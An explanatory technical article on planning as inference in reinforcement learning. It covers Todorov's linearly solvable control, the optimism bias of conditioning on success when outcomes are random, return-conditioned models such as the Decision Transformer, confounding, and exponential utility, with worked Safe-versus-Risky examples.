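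On a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links, the same procedure with ρ = 40 recovered every path length exactly, about five times faster than a dynamic programming method. Todorov had not yet compared the procedure thoroughly with specialised shortest-path algorithms. ρ also cannot be arbitrarily large, because at ρ = 70 a node 15 steps from its destination has a desirability below exp(−1050), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

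In another test, a car had to climb a hill and park at low speed. Todorov's method approximated this continuous task with a grid of states. It found a policy as good as those from two standard algorithms, and did so about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration.

### Combining solved tasks

Linearity also means that if two tasks have the same passive dynamics and the same state costs before the end, but different final costs, any weighted sum of their desirabilities solves a third task.

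Suppose the corridor's goal is at cell 0 and the pit is at cell 3. By symmetry, this task has z(1) = 2/3 and z(2) = 1/3. Now suppose both ends are acceptable, but cell 0 has a final cost of log 2, so its desirability is ½. The new task's final desirabilities are those of the reversed task plus half those of the original. Its other desirabilities combine in the same way, so we can calculate z(1) = 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3 and z(2) = 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 5/6 without solving the equations again. The walker at cell 2 now steps right with probability 0.6.

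Here the exponentials of the rewards add, so the combined task is to reach either end rather than to collect both rewards. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, contrast this with ordinary planning, where the sum of two value functions is generally not the value function of a task with the summed rewards. They illustrate the method with a two-jointed robot arm, combining the solutions for reaching individual points into an optimal policy for reaching anywhere in a rectangle, without training on the rectangle.

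The result is optimal only if the new task's exponentiated final rewards are an exact weighted sum of those from the old tasks. Otherwise, Saxe and colleagues look for the closest approximation with non-negative desirabilities, because the exponential of a reward cannot be negative.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, suggest that brains could use the same property to replan when goals change. In the corridor without step costs, for example, the random walk from cell 2 reaches cell 3 with probability 2/3 and cell 0 with probability 1/3. An agent that stores these two probabilities can find the desirability of cell 2 for any pair of final rewards by using them to weight the rewards' exponentials. Piray and Daw propose that brains store such a map for the default policy and combine it with the current goals. In simulations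 on a seven-level decision tree with random costs, this method produced average costs close to the minimum, with a slight bias towards the default policy. They suggest that this bias could help explain habits and slips of action.

### Learning desirability from experience

An agent that doesn't know the passive dynamics can estimate desirability by watching the system move. Todorov calls the method *Z-learning*. After a transition from x to x′, the agent updates its estimate for x:

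new z(x) = (1 − η) × old z(x) + η × exp(−q(x)) × z(x′)

The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks over time. Suppose the corridor walker has estimates z(1) = 0.3 and z(2) = 0.5, receives a reward of −log 2 per step and uses η = 0.1. If it steps from cell 2 to the goal, its estimate for cell 2 stays at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × ½ × 1 = 0.5. If it steps to cell 1 instead, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × ½ × 0.3 = 0.465. The correct value is an average over passive moves, so the walker can move at random and still learn what optimal control would achieve.

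In 2006 Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state. He ran both on two grids with the same random policy. They learned equally fast on the smaller grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on the larger one.

His 2009 experiment used a grid with obstacles, in which the agent could stay put or move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, at a cost of 1 per step. Since Q-learning needs a list of separate actions, he built an ordinary problem with the same optimal costs. In each cell, one action reproduced the optimal transition probabilities, and the others shifted them towards different neighbours. He set the learning rate to c/(c + t), where t is the number of updates, and tuned c by hand to 5,000 for Z-learning and 40,000 for Q-learning.

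Over ten repetitions, Z-learning outperformed Q-learning. Both did better when they acted on their current estimates, with Q-learning still taking a random action 10% of the time, than when they moved at random. However, the test favours Z-learning because the task belongs to the class for which Todorov designed the algorithm, and because Z-learning estimates one number per cell while Q-learning may need nine. The version of Z-learning that acts on its estimates also needs the passive probabilities to correct for the moves it makes more often than the passive dynamics would.

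An observer can use the same equations in reverse to infer state costs from behaviour. If a walker at cell 2 steps right three times as often as left, and the passive walk is even, then cell 3 must have three times the desirability of cell 1. Todorov shows that finding the values that best fit observed transitions is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The linear equation then gives the state costs. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same model to animals. The inference assumes that the animal trades reward against KL divergence, and that the observer knows how the animal would behave without control.

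### Controlling the transitions themselves

All these results require the controller to be able to reshape the transitions. Dvijotham and Todorov state the condition as a kind of interchangeability, in which anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, and the controller can influence anything that happens by chance. In the corridor, the walker avoids the pit by reducing the probability of a left step from ½ to 0. It can do this if it was choosing its steps at random, but it may not be able to if a slippery floor was moving it. Similarly, an agent that takes Risky in the two-action example cannot change the 0.3.

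The condition holds when each action leads to exactly one next state, as it does for the robot at the junction. All the randomness then comes from the agent's policy, and choosing transition probabilities is the same as choosing how often to take each action. Levine likewise treats inference as exact for deterministic dynamics and uses an approximation when the dynamics are random.

Todorov's equations can still approximate some ordinary problems. For each state, he looks for passive probabilities and a state cost that give every available action the same cost as in the original problem. He then solves the linear version and replaces each optimal set of transition probabilities with the nearest real action. He tried this on a machine that deteriorates at random over 50 time steps, with 100 levels of wear and ten levels of spending on repairs. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the best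 one, compared with 64% more for a random policy. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so the method may do worse on other problems.

Dvijotham and Todorov extended the framework to controllers that account for the variability of costs as well as their average. They replaced the KL divergence with a related family of measures, the Rényi divergences, which kept the equation linear. The controller is risk-averse when a parameter α is positive and risk-seeking when it is negative, and the limit α → 0 gives Todorov's original problems. They tested the controllers on terrain with a high, steep hill, where a small disturbance could send the system back down, and a lower, gentler hill. They report that the risk-seeking controller spent more time on the high hill and the risk-averse one on the low hill, while the original controller divided its time about evenly. All of these controllers still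 choose the transition probabilities directly.

Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, remove that assumption. They add wind and rain to Todorov's car on a hill, and point out that under his solution "our control action would modify the weather". Their state has one part that the controller influences and another that changes randomly with fixed probabilities. The controller still multiplies its default probabilities by an exponential of value, but first averages the value over the possible next states of the second part.

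Todorov's equation is linear because his method averages the exponentials instead. Without that linearity, Bušić and Meyn can no longer find the solution as an eigenvector. They start from a problem in which reward has no weight and the default behaviour is optimal, then use a differential equation to track how the solution changes as the weight increases. This solved an example with more than 1,000 states for a whole range of weights at once, in under an hour on a laptop.

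## Conditioning on success when chance affects the outcome

An agent that faces Safe and Risky can choose its action but cannot influence the gamble. The reward-weighted distribution takes no account of this, because it favours a high reward whether the agent or chance produced it. With β = 1 and an even default policy, the calculation is:

| Trajectory | Prior | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability after weighting |
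|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.302 |
| Risky, and it pays | 0.15 | 54.60 | 8.19 | 0.669 |
| Risky, and it does not pay | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.029 |

The average of exp(reward) is 7.39 for Safe and 0.3 × 54.60 + 0.7 × 1 = 17.08 for Risky. Conditioning on success therefore gives Risky a probability of 17.08 / (17.08 + 7.39) = 0.70, although Safe has the higher expected reward. It also raises the probability of the gamble's high-reward outcome, which the planner cannot control, from its true value of 30% to 96% among the Risky trajectories in the last column.

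An agent that acts on this distribution takes Risky 70% of the time, but the gamble still pays only 30% of the time. The last column implies an average reward of 3.28, but the agent actually earns 1.44, which is less than the 1.60 earned by the default policy of tossing a coin. When outcomes are certain, a larger β brings the agent closer to the best plan. Here a larger β moves the agent further from it, and at β = 3 the agent takes Risky 99% of the time.

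The calculation is correct as an inference about the past. An observer who learns that someone succeeded at this task can rightly conclude that the person probably took Risky and won. The problem arises when a planner uses the same probabilities to choose an action.

### Two ways to value an action

Planners usually work backwards from the end of a task. A *backup* is the rule that computes the value of an action from the values of the states it may lead to. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) the value of the state itself. With β = 1, exact conditioning on success gives the backup

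Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where the average E runs over the next states s′. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even if the likely outcomes are terrible. He replaces this backup with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

which holds the dynamics fixed and takes an ordinary average. In both cases, V(s) is the log of the average of exp Q(s, a) under the default policy, and the agent picks each action with its default probability times exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). If every action has only one possible next state, the two backups are identical. For Safe and Risky, they give:

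| | Optimistic backup | Backup with fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Safe | 2 | 2 |
| Value of Risky | log 17.08 = 2.84 | 1.2 |
| Probability of taking Risky | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Average reward earned | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| Probability of taking Risky at β = 3 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The optimistic value of Risky is the most the agent could get if it could change the odds of the gamble, as Todorov's controller can, with the KL divergence as a penalty for doing so. Its best choice would be to raise the chance of a payout from 0.30 to 0.96, which would give an average reward of 3.84 and a penalty of 1.00, leaving 2.84. Levine gives the same explanation, that exact conditioning treats the agent as having some control over the dynamics, subject to a penalty. An agent with any such control would use it to remove the unlikely disasters from its risky actions.

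### Deriving the second backup

Levine derives the second backup by *structured variational inference*. Variational inference approximates a distribution by the closest member of a chosen family, and "structured" means that the members of the family keep some of the dependencies between variables. The derivation, again with β = 1, is:

1. For any distribution q over trajectories, the score E_q(R) − KL(q||p) is at most log Z. This is the identity for log Z, with q now free to be something other than the reward-weighted distribution.
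2. Allow only distributions that have the true starting state and the true dynamics, so that q(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × … Only the policy π can vary.
3. The prior contains the same dynamics, so they cancel in log(q/p). What remains of KL(q||p) is the policy's expected divergence from the default policy, added up over the steps.
4. At the last step, the best policy is proportional to the default probability times exp(r), and the log of its normalising constant is V. One step earlier, the agent can affect the future only through the average of V(s′), because it cannot choose which next state occurs. This gives Q = r + E[V(s′)], and the same argument applies at every earlier step.

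In the example, the best score under this restriction is 1.678, while log Z is 2.504. The gap of 0.826 is the KL divergence between the best distribution the agent can bring about and the one it gets by conditioning on success.

The second backup also follows from Brian Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy. With a uniform default policy, the penalty in step 3 amounts to a reward for entropy, so the agent maximises expected reward plus the sum of the policy's entropies at each step. That sum, the *causal entropy*, measures how unpredictable each action is given only the states and actions up to that point, and excludes the randomness of the environment. An agent rewarded for the entropy of the whole trajectory would count the gamble's unpredictability, 0.61, in favour of Risky, and would take it 45% of the time instead of 31%. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*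 (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes Ziebart's framework as a principled foundation for control that rewards entropy.

### Is the repaired method still conditioning?

Levine calls the second backup "a bit unsatisfying" when he first introduces it, because it departs from the framework of probabilistic graphical models. His variational derivation addresses this complaint, since restricting the family of distributions is an ordinary step in variational inference. The resulting policy comes as close as the agent can get, measured by KL(q||p\*), to the distribution conditioned on success.

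Here, restricting the family specifies that the planner controls its actions but not the gamble, information that the prior over trajectories does not contain. Researchers normally restrict the family because the exact distribution is too hard to compute, and a larger family gives a better approximation. For Safe and Risky, however, computing the exact distribution takes only three multiplications, and enlarging the family to include it brings back the 70%.

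The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Suppose the planner keeps the true dynamics but minimises KL(p\*||q) instead of KL(q||p\*). It then averages over trajectories conditioned on success, and the best-fitting policy takes each action as often as it occurs in them, which returns the probability of Risky to 70%. Minimising KL(q||p\*) averages over what would happen if the agent followed the policy, so the planner judges policies by their expected reward, minus a penalty for leaving the default. This is still variational inference, but the standard for a good policy comes from expected reward, which conditioning alone does not supply. Nuijten and colleagues take a similar view of a related correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024, which adds an entropy term to the planner's objective. They say it essentially turns inference into the maximisation of expected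 reward.

Nuijten and colleagues also tested that correction, with mixed results. In a grid world called DoorKey, an agent that sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Over 100 attempts, plain conditioning succeeded 4% of the time and the corrected planner succeeded 89% of the time.

Their second environment, the Reactivity Maze, has random transitions. The goal is at one of two locations, and the agent doesn't know which. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing at the right one with its controls at full strength, and −1 for finishing at the wrong one. A safe location always gives 0.33. Over 200 attempts, plain conditioning chose the safe location every time, while the corrected planner reached the goal in 17% of attempts and averaged a reward of only 0.18. So plain conditioning does not seek risk in every task that involves chance, and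 the correction does not always raise the reward. A third planner, which also valued information, looked at a cue that revealed the goal and received a reward of 1 every time.

### Models that imitate successful records

A model that learns to predict the actions in successful trajectories is minimising KL(p\*||q). The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021). It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action, given the past and the *return*, the total reward still to come. To use the model, one specifies a high return and carries out the actions it predicts.

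Conditioning on an exact return involves no exponential, but luck causes the same problem. In the records of Safe and Risky, only winning gambles have a return of 4, so a model asked for 4 will always take Risky and average 1.2. If asked for 2, it will always take Safe, but the user has to know that 2 is the best return an agent can count on.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a similar test with three actions: one always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. The recorded players chose at random. Among the plays that received a reward of exactly 1, a third came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A model that copies these plays averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, however much data it has.

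Their other tasks were Connect Four, against an opponent that failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. They compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action, and with a method of their own called ESPER. The best possible score in each task is 1:

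| Task | Recorded steps | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 1 million | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 5 million | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three training runs, using the request that worked best for each model. The Connect Four comparison is uncertain because Paster and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the Decision Transformer could not average more than 0.2. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million steps than with 5% of them.

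ESPER lets the user request an average return over a cluster of trajectories instead of the return of a single trajectory. One neural network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters, and another predicts how the environment will respond to each action. Training penalises the first network when its clusters improve the second network's predictions. A cluster of only winning gambles would improve them a great deal, so training discourages it. ESPER then labels each trajectory with its cluster's average return and learns to predict actions from these labels. In the two-action example, it could form one cluster for Safe and one for Risky, with labels of 2 and 1.2. The highest label the user can request is then 2, which leads to Safe.

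ESPER rests on a proof by Paster and colleagues that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the recorded transition probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on a return of 4 raises the gamble's chance of winning from 0.3 to 1, so the model cannot reliably achieve that return. In practice, ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

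### How much chance is too much?

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the damage that chance can do. Their bound has three ingredients:

- ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response.
- α is the smallest fraction of recorded trajectories, from any starting state, that achieve the requested return.
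- H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent's expected return then falls short of the requested one by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², if the rewards already collected are subtracted from the request at each step. In a ten-step task with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01 the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing. If ε is zero and the records include trajectories with the best achievable return, requesting that return gives optimal behaviour.

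A small amount of chance can do serious harm when an agent is conditioned on success. In one example, the first action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the second gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. An agent asked for a reward of 1 always takes the second action and receives 0.1 on average. If asked for 0.9, it takes the first action and receives 0.9 every time.

In the second example, no requested payoff makes the agent reliably choose the better action. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. The better one pays 1 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, but the recorded players took the better action only 10% of the time. Both actions therefore produce equally many wins, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, and an agent conditioned on a payoff of 1 chooses each half the time. It earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.9 for always taking the better action.

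An average of 0.5 is still much better than the recorded players' 0.18. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that when success is a yes-or-no event, copying the actions that led to success never lowers the probability of success, even if the environment is random. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their squared mean. Here the relative improvement is 1.78, which raises the probability of success from 0.18 to 0.5.

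According to Russo, exact conditioning fails because it barely changes the policy. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and appear equally often in the records. Conditioning on success raises the policy's success probability from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always taking the better action would raise it to 0.505, so conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

Russo's theorem is consistent with the Safe and Risky calculation, in which conditioning lowered the average reward from 1.60 to 1.44, because the theorem concerns the success rate, not the average reward. The probability of success is exp(reward − 4), where 4 is the largest reward, so Safe succeeds with probability exp(−2) = 0.135 and Risky with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × exp(−4) = 0.313. Conditioning raises the overall success rate from 0.224 to 0.259, as the theorem requires. Each action's success probability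 is proportional to its average exp(reward), so the planner behaves as though it had an exponential utility function.

Russo suggests a safer definition, which uses the return itself, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of success. Dividing the rewards by 4 makes Safe succeed half the time and Risky 30% of the time. Conditioning then gives Risky a probability of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and raises the average reward from 1.60 to 1.70. Repeating the procedure on the agent's new behaviour multiplies the odds of Risky by 0.6 each time, so the agent approaches the best policy. With the exponential definition, each repetition would multiply those odds by 2.31.

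The planner still infers good luck under the safer definition, because Risky succeeds only when the gamble turns out well. It overestimates its chance of success, but its choices improve. Optimism about luck therefore does not by itself explain why the original planner prefers Risky. That preference also requires the exponential, which gives a reward of 4 more than seven times the weight of a reward of 2.

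Practitioners often define success as a return above some threshold, which can help or hurt. Russo gives an example with 100 actions, where one has payoffs clustered around 0.9 and the other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs that tend to fall near 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good action succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical other action about 30%, so conditioning picks out the good one much more sharply than the safer definition does. With a threshold of 0.99, the good action succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical other action about 6%, so conditioning favours the volatile actions and lowers the average payoff. The loss is tiny here, since the average can only fall from 0.504 to 0.5, but it would be larger if the volatile actions had lower averages.

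Russo's results concern exact conditioning, and he did not train any models. Other researchers continue to modify the Decision Transformer. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists ESPER among the remedies for chance, along with methods that separate out hidden variables. It also lists methods that condition on *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. For games with random transitions, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) proposes relabelling the recorded trajectories before training.

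### Acts as evidence and acts as interventions

So far, the records have shown correctly how often each action works. They can be misleading if the recorded players knew something that the agent does not. Suppose 1,000 people have faced Safe and Risky. Half of them can foresee how the gamble will turn out, and they take Risky only when it will pay. The rest cannot, and take Risky half the time:

| Players | Number | Took Risky | Won |
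|---|---|---|---|
| Can foresee the gamble | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Cannot foresee it | 500 | 250 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 225 |

In the records, Risky wins 225 times out of 400, or 56% of the time, for an average reward of 2.25, which is more than Safe gives. But if an experimenter made everyone take Risky, it would win 30% of the time and average 1.2. The first figures come from *conditioning* on the act and the second from *intervening*. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(win | Risky) is 0.56, while P(win | do(Risky)) is 0.30. The two differ because the coming result of the gamble affects both who takes Risky and what reward they get. Statisticians call such a factor a *confounder*.

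Holding the dynamics fixed doesn't correct this error. A planner that learns its dynamics from the records will use the wrong average, value Risky at 2.25 and take it 56% of the time at β = 1, or more often with a larger β. ESPER would label Risky with the same 2.25. More records of the same kind would make this figure more precise without correcting it.

The planner needs either records that show which players could foresee the gamble or the chance to try Risky for itself. With such records, a planner without foresight can look only at the players who also lacked it, who won 75 times out of 250. Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the recorded players choose using only the state that the planner sees. The original example meets this requirement because its default policy picks actions at random.

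Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how the same confusion arises when a sequence model generates actions of its own. Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box. Now the model has to choose without being told:

1. It has seen the expert open each box equally often, so it picks one at random, say box 1.
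2. It adds "box 1" to its history and conditions on it, as it would on the expert's choice.
3. In the records, whoever opens box 1 finds the prize there. The model now predicts a prize with probability 1, when the true probability is 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*, because the model has taken its own action as evidence about the world. They solve it by treating the model's own actions as interventions and conditioning only on what it observes. After the model opens a box and sees what is inside, ordinary conditioning takes each possible position of the prize and multiplies its prior probability by the chance that the expert would have made this choice and by the chance of this observation. The corrected update leaves out the chance of the expert's choice, so the model learns where the prize is only from seeing what is inside box 1, and not from having chosen it.

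Knowing which factor to leave out requires knowing what causes what. If choosing a box made the prize appear there, the model would be right to predict that the prize is in the box it chose. The records could be identical whether or not the choice affects where the prize is, so a model cannot always learn the difference from the joint distribution alone. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it treats an action as selecting which distribution over outcomes applies, rather than as an event in the world with its own probability.

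The argument also applies to requests for a particular return. Ortega and colleagues point out that the agent chooses its goal, so conditioning on the goal as if it had been observed introduces false information about hidden facts. If the result of the gamble is already fixed but unknown, the model assigns probability 1 to this gamble paying when asked for a return of 4. Tolpin and Dobkin made much the same complaint about Alice's plan to meet Bob.

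The harm depends on how much the model can observe. If its observations reveal the hidden facts that the expert used, its own actions add no false evidence about them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) explains that a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess, but that a model that predicts a capable expert usually does not make a comparably capable agent.

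### Evidential and causal decision theory

The difference between conditioning and intervening also separates two philosophical accounts of expected utility. *Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, while *causal decision theory* weights it by how likely the act is to bring it about. If an agent treated its own choice as one more entry in the table of 1,000 players, Risky would have an expected utility of 2.25 under evidential decision theory, and the agent would choose it. Under causal decision theory, Risky would have an expected utility of 1.2, and the agent would choose Safe.

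A defender of evidential decision theory can reply that the agent also knows it cannot foresee the gamble's outcome, and should condition on that as well. Its probability of winning with Risky is then 0.3, and both theories recommend Safe. On this reply, the error comes from using the wrong evidence, and the example gives no reason to reject evidential decision theory.

Conditioning on success also differs from evidential decision theory. In the original example, where nobody has foresight, causal and evidential decision theory both value Risky at 1.2 if utility equals reward, yet conditioning on success still favours Risky. An evidential agent calculates the expected utility given each act and picks the best act. A planner that conditions on success calculates how probable each act is given success, and exponentiating the reward gives a rare large win disproportionate weight. This calculation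 uses the probability of success given each act, so a planner that takes that probability from confounded records makes the same mistake as an evidential agent that ignores what it knows about itself.

Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree when the choice remains evidence after the agent has taken everything it knows into account. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor that is right 90% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds $1,000. The agent's expected payoff is $900,000 given that it takes only the closed box and $101,000 given that it takes both, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and taking the open box as well always adds $1,000.

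A planner that learned from earlier players and conditioned on being rich would mostly take one box, because most of the rich players had done so. If it instead followed Ortega and colleagues' rule and treated its choice as an intervention, it would leave its belief about the closed box unchanged and value taking both boxes more highly than taking one.

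## How a reward density relates to a utility function

An agent that weights trajectories by exp(βR) can favour Risky even though Safe has the higher expected reward. An observer who saw only its choices would therefore not conclude that its utility function is reward. The utility function the observer should infer depends on what the exponential represents. It may be the probability that a success variable is "yes", or it may define a target distribution of outcomes that the agent tries to bring about. The same rewards can lead to different choices under these two interpretations.

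### Choosing the act most likely to succeed

Suppose an agent does not sample its actions but picks the act that makes success most probable. Let f(R) be the probability of success after a reward of R. The probability of success given an act is then an average over the act's possible outcomes:

P(success | act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × f(R(outcome))

This is the formula for expected utility, with f as the utility function. The agent maximises the expectation of f, whichever function the designer chose to turn reward into a probability. We call this function the *link*.

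The exponential link is f(R) = exp(β(R − M)), where M is the largest possible reward. Subtracting M multiplies every value by the same constant, which doesn't change the agent's choices, so the agent acts on the utility function exp(βR). Reward is therefore 1/β times the logarithm of utility. At β = 1, rewards of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to utilities of 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

With a linear link, the agent maximises expected reward. Under Russo's safer definition of success, for example, the success probabilities of 0.5 for Safe and 0.3 for Risky are their expected rewards on a different scale. Gregory Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988) used this link so that software for probabilistic inference could solve decision problems. Cooper replaced the quantity to be maximised with a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is the quantity's value minus its lowest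 possible value, divided by its range.

Cooper's example can be read as a choice between two treatments for a patient who, given a test result, has a 62% chance of having a disease. The first treatment is worth 4 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not, and the second is worth −3 if the patient has it and 7 if not. Adding 3 and dividing by 10 turns these values into success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 for the first treatment, and 0 and 1 for the second. The first treatment then succeeds with probability 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.51 and the second with probability 0.38, so the agent chooses the first. Reversing the conversion gives the first treatment's expected value, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. With an exponential link and β = 1, the agent would choose the second treatment instead, because the average of exp(value) is about 34 for the first and 417 for the second.

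*Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams* credits Cooper with starting this line of research and Shachter and Peot with improving the method. In *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (1992), Shachter and Peot also rescaled values to between 0 and 1 and treated the resulting success variable as observed. This form of planning as inference is older than the exponential version and agrees with ordinary decision theory.

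*Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) shows that the converse also holds. If an agent maximises the expectation of a bounded, continuous utility function that rises with the outcome, the function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The utility of an outcome x can then be read as the probability that a random benchmark is no higher than x, and the agent ranks gambles by their probability of doing at least as well as the benchmark.

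In the two-action example, an agent that maximises expected reward has a benchmark that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. The reward from Safe is at least as high as the benchmark half the time, and the reward from Risky is 30% of the time. For an agent with exponential utility and β = 1, the benchmark is usually near the top of the range and exceeds 3.3 half the time. This lowers the figure for Safe to 12%, while the figure for Risky stays at 30%. A risk-averse agent's benchmark is usually low, so a modest but certain reward usually meets it.

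The benchmark gives the success variable a literal meaning, but it is not obvious what the benchmark would be. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest the value of walking away from the decision, a minimum acceptable result that the agent does not know exactly, or a standard of what is fair to expect. They find none completely convincing. The benchmark must also be independent of the gambles. If it tended to be high whenever Risky paid, ranking acts by their chance of beating it would no longer match ranking them by expected utility.

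### The exponential and the sampling

The planner that conditioned on success took Risky 70% of the time, whereas an agent that maximises expected reward never takes it. Changing the link and the way of choosing separately shows where the difference comes from. The table gives the probability of taking Risky, with the average reward in brackets:

| Link | Sample acts given success | Take the act most likely to succeed |
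|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.375 (1.70) | 0 (2.00) |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.70 (1.44) | 1 (1.20) |

The exponential link reverses the ranking of the two acts. Sampling keeps the ranking but gives the lower-ranked act some of the probability. This lowers the agent's average reward by 0.30 with the linear link and raises it by 0.24 with the exponential link. The reward rises with the exponential link because the agent ranks the act with the lower expected reward first, and sampling sometimes picks the other act.

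The reversal does not depend on inferred luck. The agent in the bottom right cell uses the true odds to calculate the chance of success given each act, and it still takes Risky.

### Changing the zero and the unit of reward

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents the same preferences if we add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive constant. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, calls these changes *positive affine transformations*. When we exponentiate rewards to get an unnormalised density over trajectories, adding a constant to every trajectory's total reward leaves the normalised distribution unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by a positive constant other than 1 generally changes it.

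Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every utility by exp(βc), a permitted change that leaves the agent's preferences the same. Multiplying every reward by k raises every utility to the power k, which is not a permitted change unless k = 1. Suppose β = 0.3. The average of exp(βR) is 1.82 for Safe and 1.70 for Risky, so the agent takes Safe. Recording the same rewards in units half the size doubles them to 4 for Safe and 8 or 0 for Risky. The averages are then 3.32 and 4.01, so the agent takes Risky.

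Doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. The preference between Safe and Risky changes where their expected utilities are equal. If x = exp(2β), Safe has utility x and Risky has expected utility 0.3x² + 0.7. These are equal at x = 1 (β = 0) and x = 7/3 (β = ½ log(7/3) ≈ 0.424). Risky is the better act for any β above 0.424.

The break-even probability, at which the agent would be indifferent between the two acts, is 1/(1 + exp(2β)). The *certain equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed reward that the agent considers exactly as good. For exponential utility, it is (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]:

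| β | Break-even probability | Certain equivalent of Risky | Preferred act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.500 | 1.20 | Safe |
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 1.38 | Safe |
| 0.424 | 0.300 | 2.00 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.119 | 2.84 | Risky |
| 3 | 0.002 | 3.60 | Risky |

For small β, the certain equivalent is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times the variance of the reward. Risky has an average reward of 1.2 and a variance of 3.36, so at β = 0.1 its certain equivalent is approximately 1.2 + 0.05 × 3.36 = 1.37. When chance affects the outcome, a larger β therefore makes the agent more risk-seeking.

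All of this is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which applies to the function whose expectation the agent maximises. That function is exp(βR), not R. An agent that takes the act most likely to succeed would behave the same if the designer multiplied exp(βR) by a positive number or added a constant to it.

Adding a constant to every utility can change the behaviour of an agent that samples actions in proportion to their expected utility. In the two-action example, adding 10 to each utility leaves Risky ahead, at 27.1 to 17.4, but lowers the probability of sampling it from 0.70 to 0.61. That probability depends on the ratio of the two expected utilities, which preferences over lotteries do not determine. So an observer who knew all of these preferences could predict what an agent that takes the best action would choose, but not how often a sampling agent would take each action.

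### Risk-sensitive control

Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced exponential utility to the theory of Markov decision processes in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, where they maximised the certain equivalent of the reward instead of its average. According to a reader's notes on the article, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), this choice rests on the assumption that if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the certain equivalent rises by that amount too. Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

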